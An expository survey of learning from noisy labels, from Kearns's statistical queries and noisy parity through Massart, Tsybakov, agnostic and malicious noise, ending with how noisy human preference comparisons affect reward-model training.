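Any class that a learner can learn efficiently from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable under random classification noise. Kearns found that practically every class with an efficient noise-free algorithm can be learned efficiently from statistical queries, although researchers sometimes had to redesign the algorithm. For example, a few wrong labels can defeat the usual algorithm for learning rectangles. The statistical-query version cuts each axis into narrow strips that are about equally likely to contain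 a random point. It then estimates the share of positive points in each strip and places the rectangle's edges where that share first rises clearly above zero.

The redesign can increase the amount of data a learner needs. For conjunctions in which only r of the n attributes matter, David Haussler's noise-free algorithm needs a sample that grows in proportion to r and only logarithmically with n. The sample bound for Kearns's noise-tolerant version is also logarithmic in n, but it grows with r³ and, for small ε, with 1/ε⁴. Kearns left open whether a better method exists.

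Kearns also showed that learning still works when the noise rate varies over time. The official can learn from an assistant who gets every search wrong on Friday afternoons, as long as the average noise rate stays below 1/2 and the timing of the mistakes is unrelated to who is travelling. The official shuffles the records before learning from them, which spreads the mistakes evenly over all kinds of traveller.

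### A rule that averages cannot reveal

The exception Kearns found is the class of *parity functions*. A parity function labels an example 1 if an odd number of the attributes in a secret subset are present, and 0 otherwise. With n attributes there are 2^n such functions.

Parity is easy to learn from perfect labels, because each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three attributes and the secret subset is {1, 3}. The examples 110, 011 and 111 then have labels 1, 1 and 0. Adding 110 and 111 attribute by attribute gives 001, and adding their labels gives 1, so attribute 3 is in the subset. Adding 011 and 111 likewise shows that attribute 1 is in the subset. Attribute 2 is not, because attribute 1 already accounts for the label of 110. This is Gaussian elimination, the usual school method for solving simultaneous equations, and it is fast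 even for thousands of attributes.

If the label of 111 is wrong, the same steps give the subset {2}. Every answer has changed, but there is no sign of the error because {2} fits all three labels.

Statistical queries are almost useless for learning parity, even with perfect labels. If all combinations of attributes are equally likely, someone who knows all but one of the attributes in the subset still cannot predict the label better than a coin flip, so averages cannot reveal partial progress towards finding the subset. Kearns showed that, for any fixed query, the correct reply has a variance of at most 1/2^(n+2) when the secret subset is picked at random. By Chebyshev's inequality, a single fixed reply is therefore within the tolerance τ of the correct one for all but a fraction 1/(2^(n+2)τ²) of the subsets. With n = 100 and τ = 0.001, a million queries rule out fewer than one subset in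 10^18. This lower bound does not depend on any unproven assumption about computing.

At 20% noise, 724 random examples are enough to identify a parity function on 100 attributes with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as in Laird's bound. The difficulty is searching the 10^30 possible subsets of attributes for the right one. *Statistical Algorithms and a Lower Bound for Detecting Planted Cliques* (Feldman and colleagues, 2013) still described parity as the only known exception to the rule that efficiently learnable classes are also learnable from statistical queries.

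### Adding up fewer labels

Gaussian elimination fails under noise because it adds many labels together. In 2000, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, gave the formula: the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s.

Noise at rate η shrinks the signal in an average of labels by a factor of 1 − 2η, however many labels are averaged, but it shrinks the signal in a sum modulo 2 by that factor for every label included. At 20% noise, a sum of two labels is right 68% of the time and a sum of ten about 50.3%. Gaussian elimination on 100 attributes may add about 50 labels together, and a majority vote would need around 10^22 such sums to recover the correct answer.

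Their algorithm uses far more examples than are needed to determine the answer, so that it can work with much shorter sums. It divides each list of attributes into blocks and groups together the examples that are identical in the last block. In each group it picks one example and adds it to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros. It repeats this for the next block. Each round doubles the number of original labels in each sum but clears a whole block. Eventually some sum has a single 1 left, in the position of attribute 1. The label of that sum is weak evidence about whether attribute 1 is in the secret subset. The algorithm gathers more evidence from fresh examples and treats the other attributes in the same way.

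With 256 attributes, for example, the algorithm can use four blocks of 64. Each run starts with 2^66 examples and ends with a sum of eight labels, which is right 50.8% of the time at 20% noise. Finding the whole subset takes roughly 2^90 examples, which is too many to be practical but far fewer than the 2^256 subsets in a brute-force search. For n attributes, the algorithm's running time and number of examples are both 2^O(n/log n), compared with 2^n steps for brute force.

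This modest saving settled a theoretical question by giving the first known class that can be learned efficiently from noisy examples but not from statistical queries. In this class, the secret subset can include only the first k attributes, where k is about log n · log log n. The algorithm learns the class in time polynomial in n at any fixed noise rate, but statistical queries fail because the class contains too many unrelated rules. Queries about groups of up to O(log n) examples would not make the class efficiently learnable either.

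The separation holds for each fixed noise rate, but not under Angluin and Laird's stricter 1988 definition of efficiency, as Blum and colleagues mention in a footnote. That definition allows running time to grow only polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η_b). The new algorithm adds up about log n labels at a time, so the power of n in its running time depends on the noise rate and grows without limit as η approaches 1/2.

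### Can noise alone make an easy problem infeasible?

Angluin and Laird ended their article by asking whether there is any class that a learner can learn efficiently without noise but not with some reasonable level of it. Parity is the leading candidate. The 2000 algorithm learns noisy parity faster than brute force, but its running time is still far from polynomial.

It would be very hard to prove unconditionally that noise can make a class of rules infeasible to learn. For any class whose rules are short to write down and quick to evaluate, such a proof would also prove P ≠ NP. If P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve, a computer could find the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels in polynomial time, so noise could never make such a class infeasible to learn.

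Researchers therefore treat the hardness of noisy parity as an assumption. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that, at a fixed noise rate below 1/2, no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers a random secret subset with constant probability once the number of attributes is large. It then uses this assumption to show that another learning problem is hard. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) notes that noisy parity resembles *learning with errors*, in which the arithmetic is modulo a larger number and the errors are small amounts added to the answers. Lattice-based encryption relies on such problems.

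AI systems made progress on several related problems in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a proof that the closest vector problem, a basic question about lattices, is hard even to approximate. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that Anthropic released four papers on lattices at the end of November. One describes a better quantum attack on two encryption standards, but the attack is far too slow to use. The other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to derive an attack that depends on a theorem from another preprint and has no practical use.

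Neither these results nor the new 3-SAT algorithms give a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy parity or rule one out. A direct translation into 3-SAT splits each parity equation, which involves about half of the n unknowns, into small conditions, and this adds about n/2 variables per equation. Translating n equations therefore produces on the order of n² variables, and the new algorithms' running time of 2^o(n²) may be no better than trying all 2^n subsets.

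The difficulty seems to depend on the errors being independent. *Toward Quantum Advantage in Learning Parities with Structured Noise* (2026) analyses a version in which labels arrive in groups and the errors within each group obey a known constraint, for example that at most a third of the group's labels are wrong. If a polynomial of fixed degree can express the constraint, algebraic methods recover the secret in polynomial time. Independent errors are the easiest to average out, but they have no pattern that an algebraic method can use.

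### Gradient training also works on averages

Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*. At each step, the training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the network's average error on a batch of examples, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Each component of this gradient is an average over labelled examples, much like the reply to a statistical query, and the batch size limits the average's accuracy.

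With yes-or-no labels, the gradient, like a query, splits into a part that doesn't depend on the label and a part proportional to y. On average, random classification noise multiplies the second part by 1 − 2η and doesn't change the first. The labels still move the network in the right direction on average, but more weakly, and a network that learns to predict probabilities will give the correct label a probability of 1 − η instead of 1. Dividing the second part by 1 − 2η would restore the clean gradient on average, and some methods of correcting a training loss use the same division.

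Parity limits gradient-based training even when every label is correct. The online essay *The subset parity learning problem* argues that no gradient-based learner can solve parity in polynomial time with any network architecture. Kearns's variance argument supports this for gradients averaged over examples and computed to limited precision. It does not cover a gradient computed from a single example with very precise arithmetic, because that gradient is not an average and can carry detailed information about the example.

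Kearns's theorem converts an algorithm that provably learns from approximate averages into one that tolerates noise. For most large networks nobody has proved that gradient training learns this way, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will succeed under noise. Training also usually reuses the same examples many times. A sample large enough to answer one query accurately may be too small for thousands of queries that each depend on earlier answers, and a large network can memorise individual wrong labels.

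More examples solve that problem, but only if the flips are unrelated to the content of the examples. If the noise rate depends on the example x, written η(x), the noisy average becomes E[(1 − 2η(x)) y g(x)]. The factor 1 − 2η(x) can then differ between examples, and it is negative wherever most of the labels are wrong, so dividing by a single number cannot recover the clean average.

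## Errors that depend on the example or are chosen by an adversary

When the noise rate differs between examples, a learner can settle on a wrong rule even though most labels are right. Angluin and Laird show this with two kinds of traveller, a and b, all of whom are smugglers. Kind a makes up 10% of arrivals and kind b the other 90%. Searches produce the wrong result for 60% of the a's and 48% of the b's, so 49.2% of all labels are wrong.

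The target rule classifies everyone as a smuggler, so it disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that classifies only the b's as smugglers disagrees with the same share of labels on the b's, but with 40% instead of 60% on the a's. Its overall disagreement rate is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48, or 47.2%. An official who looks for the rule with the fewest disagreements will tend to choose this one and let a tenth of the smugglers through.

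More data makes this mistake more likely. The wrong labels outnumber the right ones with probability 63% after the official has searched ten a's, and about 97% after a hundred. A different method would not help, because the official would see the same data if the a's were innocent and the searches gave the wrong result for 40% of them. The average noise rate would then be 47.2%, which is also below one half.

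Suppose the label of example x is wrong with probability η(x). Each example on which a rule contradicts the target then adds 1 − 2η(x) to the rule's expected disagreements with the labels, compared with the target's. This amount is positive when η(x) is below 1/2 and negative when it is above, so the noise rate has to stay below 1/2 on each kind of example, and a low average is not enough. Human judges can be wrong more than half the time on particular kinds of question, such as those where a misconception is widespread.

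A small hypothesis class can hide the problem. If the official could only choose between accusing everyone and accusing no one, the target would still be chosen, because it would disagree with 49.2% of the labels and the alternative with 50.8%. A richer class is more likely to contain a rule that is wrong on exactly the same examples as the labels.

### Massart noise

Under *Massart noise*, or bounded noise, each example x has its own noise rate η(x), which is at most some fixed η < 1/2. The learner does not know these rates. Random classification noise is the special case in which they are all equal. Class-conditional noise, where missed smugglers and false accusations have different rates, is another special case if both rates are below 1/2.

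Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, studied an essentially equivalent model with an adversary. For each traveller, a coin lands heads with probability η, and when it does, the adversary may choose the label. An adversary who flips the correct label at every opportunity produces random classification noise. One who flips labels only for well-dressed travellers produces an error rate of η for them and zero for everyone else.

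Sloan proved that the official needs no more data when the adversary has this choice. As before, a bad rule can match the target only if at least half of the labels are wrong among the travellers on whom the two rules disagree, and declining to flip a label only reduces the number of wrong labels. Laird's figure of 843 travellers is therefore still enough for the class of 2^20 rules with ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and η_b = 0.2.

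This argument holds only if chance, not the adversary, decides which labels can be changed. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) uses this condition to separate noise from *poisoning*, in which an adversary chooses what to change, up to a limit. If two rules differ on 10% of travellers, an adversary who may alter any 20% of the labels can reverse every label that distinguishes them.

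Under Massart noise, the target still has the lowest expected rate of disagreement with the labels, but imperfect rules may be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose one rule errs on 5% of travellers, all with noise-free labels, and another errs on 10%, all with a noise rate of 40%. The first rule's disagreement rate is 5 percentage points higher than the target's, and the second's is higher by only 0.10 × (1 − 2 × 0.4), or 2 points. The second rule therefore looks better on a noisy test set, although it makes twice as many mistakes.

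### Halfspaces under Massart noise

Finding the best-fitting rule can take too long, so researchers have to determine for each class of rules whether efficient learning is possible. Most of this work on Massart noise concerns halfspaces, which are rules that flag a traveller when a weighted sum of attributes passes a threshold. Researchers usually measure error here against fresh noisy labels, so the target rule's own error is the average noise rate, called OPT, which is at most η and may be much smaller.

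Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient learner exists even for disjunctions, the simple halfspaces that label an example positive if it has at least one attribute from a list. Three decades later, nobody knew how to achieve even 49% error efficiently when the noise rate was at most 1%. In *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that works for every halfspace and every distribution of examples. Its error is at most η + ε, where η is the maximum noise rate and ε can be made as small as desired, so with at most 1% noise the error is at most slightly over 1%.

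A standard way to learn halfspaces under random classification noise is to minimise one *convex* penalty, a bowl-shaped function with no misleading local minima, over all the data. The 2019 paper proves that no such penalty works under Massart noise, even if every example lies well away from the target's boundary. Its algorithm instead uses a penalty to find a region where the current rule is reliable. For each kind of traveller, the expected penalty is

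(disagreement rate − λ) × (distance from the rule's boundary),

where λ is slightly above η. The target's disagreement rate is at most η everywhere, so its penalty is negative, and the rule that minimises the total penalty must also have a negative total. This would be impossible if the rule disagreed with more than a fraction λ of the labels beyond every possible distance from its boundary. So there is some distance beyond which the rule does well enough. The official keeps the rule for travellers beyond that distance and repeats the procedure on the rest. The result is a list of halfspaces to apply in order.

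The guarantee is weak when most labels are reliable and a few are very noisy. Suppose the searches are always right for 99% of travellers and wrong 40% of the time for the other 1%. The target disagrees with only 0.4% of the labels, but η is 0.4, so the guarantee only limits the algorithm's error to about 40%. Its error against the correct labels could be slightly higher, because the noisy labels are sometimes wrong.

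Later results suggest that efficient algorithms cannot do better in general. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) ruled out efficient statistical-query algorithms with an error below some constant fraction of η. *Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Nasser and Tiegel, 2022) raised that limit to η itself, which the 2019 algorithm matches. This result holds even if almost all labels are free of noise and the rest have the same noise rate η. The difficulty disappears only when errors are so rare that a sample large enough to learn from is likely to contain none.

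Parity showed that statistical queries do not cover every algorithm. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) therefore proves that, if learning with errors takes nearly exponential time, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant fraction of η, even when OPT is tiny. The proof uses the general learning with errors problem, whereas Smart's conditional attack concerns structured versions of it.

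The limit is computational, because the data contain enough information to do better. Nasser and Tiegel credit Massart and Nédélec with showing in 2006 that, if η is a fixed distance below 1/2, about d_VC/ε examples are enough to come within ε of OPT, ignoring logarithmic factors. The number of examples needed grows at the same rate as with perfect labels.

### Recent work on halfspaces

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly kept η + ε as the goal and found more efficient ways to reach it. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that no example lies within a distance γ of the target's boundary. Its algorithm needs about 1/(εγ)² examples, which matches the best known efficient result for random classification noise. An earlier algorithm that also outputs a single halfspace needed about 1/(γ⁴ε³). For ε = γ = 0.1, the new algorithm needs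 a thousand times fewer examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The algorithm processes one example at a time and shifts its weights towards the observed label. The shift is larger for examples near the current boundary. It is proportional to 2η if the current rule agrees with the label and to 2(1 − η) if it does not. At η = 0.2, a label that contradicts the rule therefore has four times the effect of one that supports it. For a given kind of example, the two effects cancel on average when the rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels. This helps explain why the guaranteed error rate is no lower than η.

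With perfect labels and the same margin, about 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) notes that Massart noise hardly changes this number if computing is unlimited and η is not close to 1/2. The extra factor of 1/ε in the efficient algorithm therefore comes from requiring it to run fast.

In *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) let the target change over time, as it would if smugglers changed their habits. Their efficient learner's error exceeds η by an amount proportional to Δ^(1/3), where Δ measures how much the data can change between one example and the next. With unlimited computing, the excess over OPT would be proportional to Δ^(1/2). When Δ is one in a million, these powers are 1% and 0.1%. The researchers also give evidence that no efficient algorithm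 can avoid the cube root, even when the noise is uniform.

Stronger assumptions about the examples allow an error close to OPT. If the attributes follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, polynomial time is enough for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the centre of the data. Other halfspaces seem to need somewhat more than polynomial time. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) added a test for this general case. The algorithm either rejects the data or returns a rule with a certificate that its disagreement rate is within ε of the best halfspace's. The certificate doesn't guarantee that the rule matches the truth behind the labels, because the rule that fits best can be wrong, as in the two-traveller example.

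Noise that varies between examples can be easier to handle than uniform noise. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, study halfspaces for which one label is rare. Suppose 1% of travellers are smugglers and every search has a 10% chance of being wrong. Eleven out of twelve accused travellers are innocent, and most of them look nothing like smugglers. If the mistakes fall mainly on borderline cases, the innocent people accused resemble smugglers, so averaging over the accused travellers still reveals which attributes matter.

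Their method computes that average. If the rare label's share is about ε and the number of attributes, d, is large, the method needs a sample that grows as d/ε. The best known efficient method for uniform noise needs about d/ε². Mazumdar and colleagues note that crowdsourced labels often follow the easier pattern, because annotators agree on typical cases and are close to random on ambiguous ones. Uniform noise is more like what annotators produce when they answer without looking at the examples.

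### Tsybakov noise

A borderline traveller may be nearly impossible to judge, and then no fixed bound below 1/2 holds for everyone. *Tsybakov noise* allows rates arbitrarily close to 1/2 as long as they are rare. For constants A > 0 and α between 0 and 1, it requires

Pr[η(x) ≥ 1/2 − t] ≤ A·t^(α/(1−α)) for every t between 0 and 1/2.

With A = 1 and α = 1/2, at most 10% of travellers may have a noise rate of 40% or more, and at most 1% may have a rate of 49% or more. A smaller α permits more of these difficult cases.

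The target still has the lowest expected disagreement rate, but finding it takes more data. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, proved that the number of examples needed to come within ε of the target's disagreement rate is of the order of

(d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε^(2−α).

This result closed a logarithmic gap that had been open for twenty years. The algorithm divides the examples into regions with roughly similar noise levels and limits the rule's errors in each region separately. At ε = 0.01, the factor 1/ε^(2−α) is 1,000 for α = 1/2. It falls toward 100 as α approaches 1 and rises toward 10,000 as α approaches 0.

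A rule can disagree with the labels only slightly more often than the target does and still be wrong about many borderline travellers, because those mistakes barely change its disagreement rate. With α = 1/2 and a constant of 1 in the relevant bound, a rule whose disagreement rate is within 0.0001 of the target's may contradict the target on 1% of travellers. The official needs far more data to get these cases right.

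Efficient learning is harder here than under Massart noise. Nasser and Tiegel show that no efficient statistical-query algorithm for learning halfspaces under arbitrary distributions can guarantee an error noticeably below 1/2. Efficient algorithms are known for some well-behaved distributions.

### Agnostic learning

*Agnostic learning* makes no assumptions about how the labels arise. They may come from a rule outside the class, from biased searches or from an adversary who saw the whole population in advance. The learner only has to find a rule whose disagreement rate with the labels is within ε of the lowest in the class. With unlimited computing, about (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough.

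In the two-traveller example, an agnostic learner meets its guarantee by choosing the wrong rule. The guarantee is about agreement with the labels, so it limits the rule's true error only if the labels are close to the truth. Suppose a fraction η of the labels is wrong, in any pattern. The target disagrees with that fraction of the labels, so the learner's rule disagrees with at most η + ε of them. The rule and the target therefore differ on at most 2η + ε of travellers.

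With 10% of labels wrong, this bound is 20% plus ε. More data reduces ε but not the 20%. If the wrong labels all belong to smugglers with the same type of false-bottomed suitcase, a sufficiently flexible class contains a rule that classifies those smugglers as innocent and fits the labels perfectly.

Agnostic learning of halfspaces also appears to be computationally hard. Nasser and Tiegel describe a 2016 result by Daniely that rests on an assumption about another problem. It implies that, for arbitrary distributions, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than guessing, even when the best halfspace is almost perfect.

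### Malicious noise

In the models above, the descriptions of travellers are genuine. Under *malicious noise*, an adversary has a chance η on each draw to replace the whole example, both the description and the label. The adversary may know the target rule, the learning algorithm and everything that has happened so far. Angluin and Laird imagine a band of smugglers who sometimes pass through customs without contraband, or plant it on other people, to confuse the official during training.

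To find the tolerable rate, they compare the target with a bad rule once more. In the worst case, the target disagrees with every planted example, which gives it a disagreement rate of at most η. A bad rule is wrong on more than a fraction ε of genuine travellers, who make up 1 − η of the data. Even if it agrees with every planted example, its disagreement rate is more than ε(1 − η). The target is sure to come out ahead if η < ε(1 − η), or

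η < ε/(1 + ε).

For ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1%. For ε = 0.01, it is just under 1%.

Kearns and Ming Li proved that no algorithm can tolerate a higher rate, however much data and computing it has. Diochnos gives a version of the proof with two kinds of traveller. Suppose ε = 0.1 and 10% of genuine arrivals wear red scarves. Two rules disagree about these travellers but agree about everyone else. Out of 1,100 examples, the adversary replaces about 100 with travellers in red scarves who have the wrong label. The 1,000 genuine examples include about 100 travellers in red scarves with the right label. Whichever rule is true, the official sees equal numbers of + and − labels on travellers in red scarves, so can only guess how to label them.

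An adversary who controls only labels could not do this. With a 9.1% chance of changing each label, they would corrupt about 9 of every 100 labels for red scarves, and the majority would still be right. Malicious noise is more harmful because the adversary can concentrate all the false examples on one rare kind of traveller.

The limit also shows what a given amount of malicious noise costs in accuracy. If 5% of examples are malicious, no learner can guarantee an error of 5.26% or less. Above this floor, data still helps, but the sample grows quickly as the noise approaches the limit. Angluin and Laird's halfway-line argument, with the smaller gap ε − η(1 + ε), gives these sufficient sample sizes for the class of 2^20 rules with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05:

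| Malicious noise rate | Sufficient number of travellers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,510 |
| 5% | 17,335 |
| 8% | 243,775 |

These figures assume that the official can search the whole class for the best-fitting rule. Angluin and Laird also analyse an efficient learner for k-CNF formulas that uses only positive examples and discards every clause that too many of those examples violate. Each of the M possible clauses gets an equal share of the permitted error, so the learner tolerates only noise rates below ε/(M + ε). With twenty attributes, k = 2 and ε = 0.1, M is at most 1,681, which gives a limit of about one malicious example in 16,800.

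### Errors in the attributes

Random noise can also change an example's attributes while leaving its label correct. Sloan analysed a model in which each yes-or-no attribute flips independently with the same probability. In this model, a learner that minimises disagreements can guarantee an error of at most ε only if the flip probability is below ε.

For example, suppose 90% of travellers are smugglers with a suitcase and 10% are innocent people without one. If the official wrongly records whether a traveller has a suitcase 20% of the time, 8% of all travellers are innocent and correctly recorded as having no suitcase, while 18% are smugglers wrongly recorded as having none. Most people recorded without a suitcase are therefore smugglers, so the best-fitting rule accuses everyone. It is wrong about the 10% who are innocent, although every label is right.

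Sloan cites an algorithm that does better for k-DNF formulas (lists of alternatives, each a combination of at most k conditions). It tolerates any attribute noise rate below 1/2, provided it is given the exact rate. Quinlan's experiments had found attribute errors less harmful than wrong labels. Sloan suggests that the theory may look more pessimistic because it has to cover the worst possible distribution of examples.

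### Tolerable noise rates compared

The middle column gives the noise rates at which a learner with enough data and unlimited computing can achieve the guarantee in the right column. The entry for attribute noise is only an upper limit, so the guarantee may be impossible even at lower rates.

| Noise model | Tolerable rate | What the learner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Random classification noise | Any uniform rate below 1/2 | The target, to any accuracy |
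| Massart noise | Any rates up to a fixed bound below 1/2 | The target, to any accuracy; known efficient halfspace learners for arbitrary distributions guarantee only an error of η + ε against the labels |
| Tsybakov noise | Rates may approach 1/2, but only rarely | The target, to any accuracy, with more data |
| Agnostic learning | Any | The rule that best fits the labels, within ε; it differs from the target on at most 2η + ε of examples if a fraction η of labels is wrong |
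| Malicious noise | Below ε/(1 + ε) | The target, with error at most ε |
| Random attribute noise | No higher than ε if the learner minimises disagreements, and possibly lower | The target, with error at most ε, if the rate is low enough |

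## Human preference comparisons as noisy labels

The label in a preference comparison belongs to a pair of responses, but the rest of Angluin and Laird's framework carries over:

| Part of the theory | Customs search | Preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A traveller's description | A prompt with two responses |
| Label | Smuggler or innocent | Which response the judge prefers |
| Target rule | Who is really smuggling | The true ranking of the responses to each prompt |
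| Hypothesis class | The rules the official considers | The reward models the developer could fit |
| Noise | Searches that give the wrong result | Judgements that favour the worse response |

The true ranking is harder to define than the presence of contraband, which a more thorough search could settle. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) defines it as the evaluation a judge would reach after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. People who want different things from a response may not share a single ranking, but we can assume for now that one exists.

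A reward model gives every response a score, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. Ten responses form 45 pairs, which a judge could label in about 35 trillion ways, but only 3,628,800 of those labelings are consistent with a ranking. If every comparison had the same 20% chance of being wrong, about 905 random comparisons would be enough, by Laird's bound, to find a ranking that misorders at most 10% of the pairs, with 95% confidence.

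Developers rarely have that many comparisons for one prompt. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that each response in a training set typically appears in only one comparison. The reward model therefore has to estimate scores from features that many responses share.

### The Bradley–Terry model as a noise model

Judges presumably make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. The Bradley–Terry model turns this idea into a formula. Each response has a reward r, and

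Pr(the judge prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If A is better than B by a reward gap of Δ = r_A − r_B, the judge makes the wrong choice with probability σ(−Δ), which is 40% at Δ = 0.4, 27% at Δ = 1, 12% at Δ = 2 and 2% at Δ = 4.

The noise rate depends on the example but never exceeds 1/2, and it reaches 1/2 only when the responses are equally good, so averaging independent judgements recovers the ranking. The number of judgements needed for each pair is again proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)². This factor is about 26 at Δ = 0.4 and 1.7 at Δ = 2. Because gaps can be arbitrarily small, no fixed bound below 1/2 covers every pair, and this noise resembles Tsybakov noise more than Massart noise. A mistake loses the least reward on the pairs that need the most judgements.

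The judges' mistakes carry information about how much better one response is than another. Judges who never erred would reveal only the order of the responses. Under Bradley–Terry, if A beats B with probability p, the gap between their rewards is Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, the gaps are about 0.4 and 2, so A should beat C about 92% of the time. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons can't show how good the responses are in absolute terms.

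All of this assumes that a human judge's reliability depends only on the reward gap and that no kind of response fools judges more than half the time. Sun and colleagues assume only that the chance of a correct choice rises from 1/2 towards 1 as the gap grows. This still rules out a misconception that most judges share.

### Differences that judges overlook

Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Suppose two answers about a medicine are identical except that one has a misplaced decimal point in the dose. The true difference in quality is large, but judges who don't check the dose will split about evenly, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices will give the answers nearly equal scores.

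In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing A are b + βΔ. The multiplier β measures how much attention the judge gives to the relevant difference, Δ, and b is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. When b is zero and β is known, the number of labels needed to tell which response is better grows as 1/(β²Δ²), so halving either β or Δ quadruples it. When b is not zero, it can outweigh βΔ, so that most labels favor the worse response. The labels alone are not enough to detect this, because any set of rewards, combined with suitable default tendencies, would produce exactly the same choices.

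The fit can rank responses wrongly even when b is zero and the majority prefers the better response in every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true order is A, B, C. Judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they notice the difference between B and C more easily and prefer B 88% of the time. No set of scores matches all three rates. If each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their average win rate. B averages 64% and A averages 60%, so the fit puts B first however many labels it uses.

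Angluin and Laird's method of choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements would pick the true ranking here, which contradicts about 31% of the labels, compared with about 37% for the ranking with B first. The Bradley–Terry fit instead minimises a convex penalty, and convex penalties can also fail for halfspaces under Massart noise.

Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After excluding ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 32 models. Cycles that no set of scores can represent accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where Bradley–Terry was exactly true. The excess is statistically significant (p = 0.008) but small, and it may have other causes, since pooling votes from different people and prompts can create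 cycles. The test concerns average win rates between models, so it provides little evidence about whether judges notice a wrong dose in a particular answer.

### How many comparisons a reward model needs

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. For a language model, the features can be the values the network computes just before its last layer. The learner chooses the weights that make the observed labels most likely. This is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Standard software solves it quickly, whereas finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels can be NP-hard.

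Leaving aside a small correction term, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated reward gaps, measured over the compared pairs, is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n)),

where n is the number of comparisons and C is a constant. The quantity γ is 1/(2 + e^R + e^(−R)), where R is the largest absolute reward that the assumptions allow. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes a number of comparisons on the order of

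(d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²).

Angluin and Laird's 1988 bound on the sample size is 2 ln(2N/δ)/(ε²(1 − 2η_b)²). In the 2023 bound, the number of features d plays the same role as ln N, because the number of distinguishable sets of weights grows exponentially with d. Both bounds contain 1/ε², but ε is the share of wrong verdicts in the 1988 bound and the error in the size of the reward gap in the 2023 bound.

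This difference in what ε measures changes the effect of noise. The 1988 factor 1/(1 − 2η_b)² grows as the labels become closer to random, but 1/γ² grows when some gaps may be so large that judges hardly ever err, because a response that always wins gives little indication of how much better it is. The factor 1/γ² is about 26 at R = 1 and 3,200 at R = 4. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a sharper bound in which the number of comparisons grows with 1/γ, apart from logarithmic factors. At R = 4, where γ is about 1/57, this reduces the factor from 3,200 to 57.

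A developer who only wants to pick the best response can tolerate some error in the estimated reward gaps if the best response usually wins by a clear margin. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) expresses this with a condition of the same form as Tsybakov's, in which a larger α means that close contests are rarer. If e is the mean squared error of the estimated rewards, the reward lost by choosing the response with the highest estimate is at most proportional to e^(1/(3−2α)) under this condition, or e^(1/3) without it. For e = 0.001, these powers are about 0.03 with α = 1/2 and 0.1 without the condition.

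Luo and colleagues' result also covers rewards that are not a weighted sum of known features, but it can then require very many comparisons. For a reward function with ten inputs and only basic smoothness, their bound shrinks no faster than n^(−1/12), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes at least 4,096 times as many.

### Comparisons must cover the responses that matter

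Angluin and Laird's guarantee applies to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. But developers use the reward model to find high-scoring responses, which may be unlike the ones that judges compared. For example, if both responses in every training pair are equally polite, no number of comparisons can show how much politeness matters.

Zhu and colleagues therefore multiply the estimation error by a coverage term, which is large when the compared pairs provide little information about the features of the best responses. They also show that choosing the response with the highest estimated reward can fail even when the data cover the best response well. In an example with four possible responses, this policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for every sample size above one.

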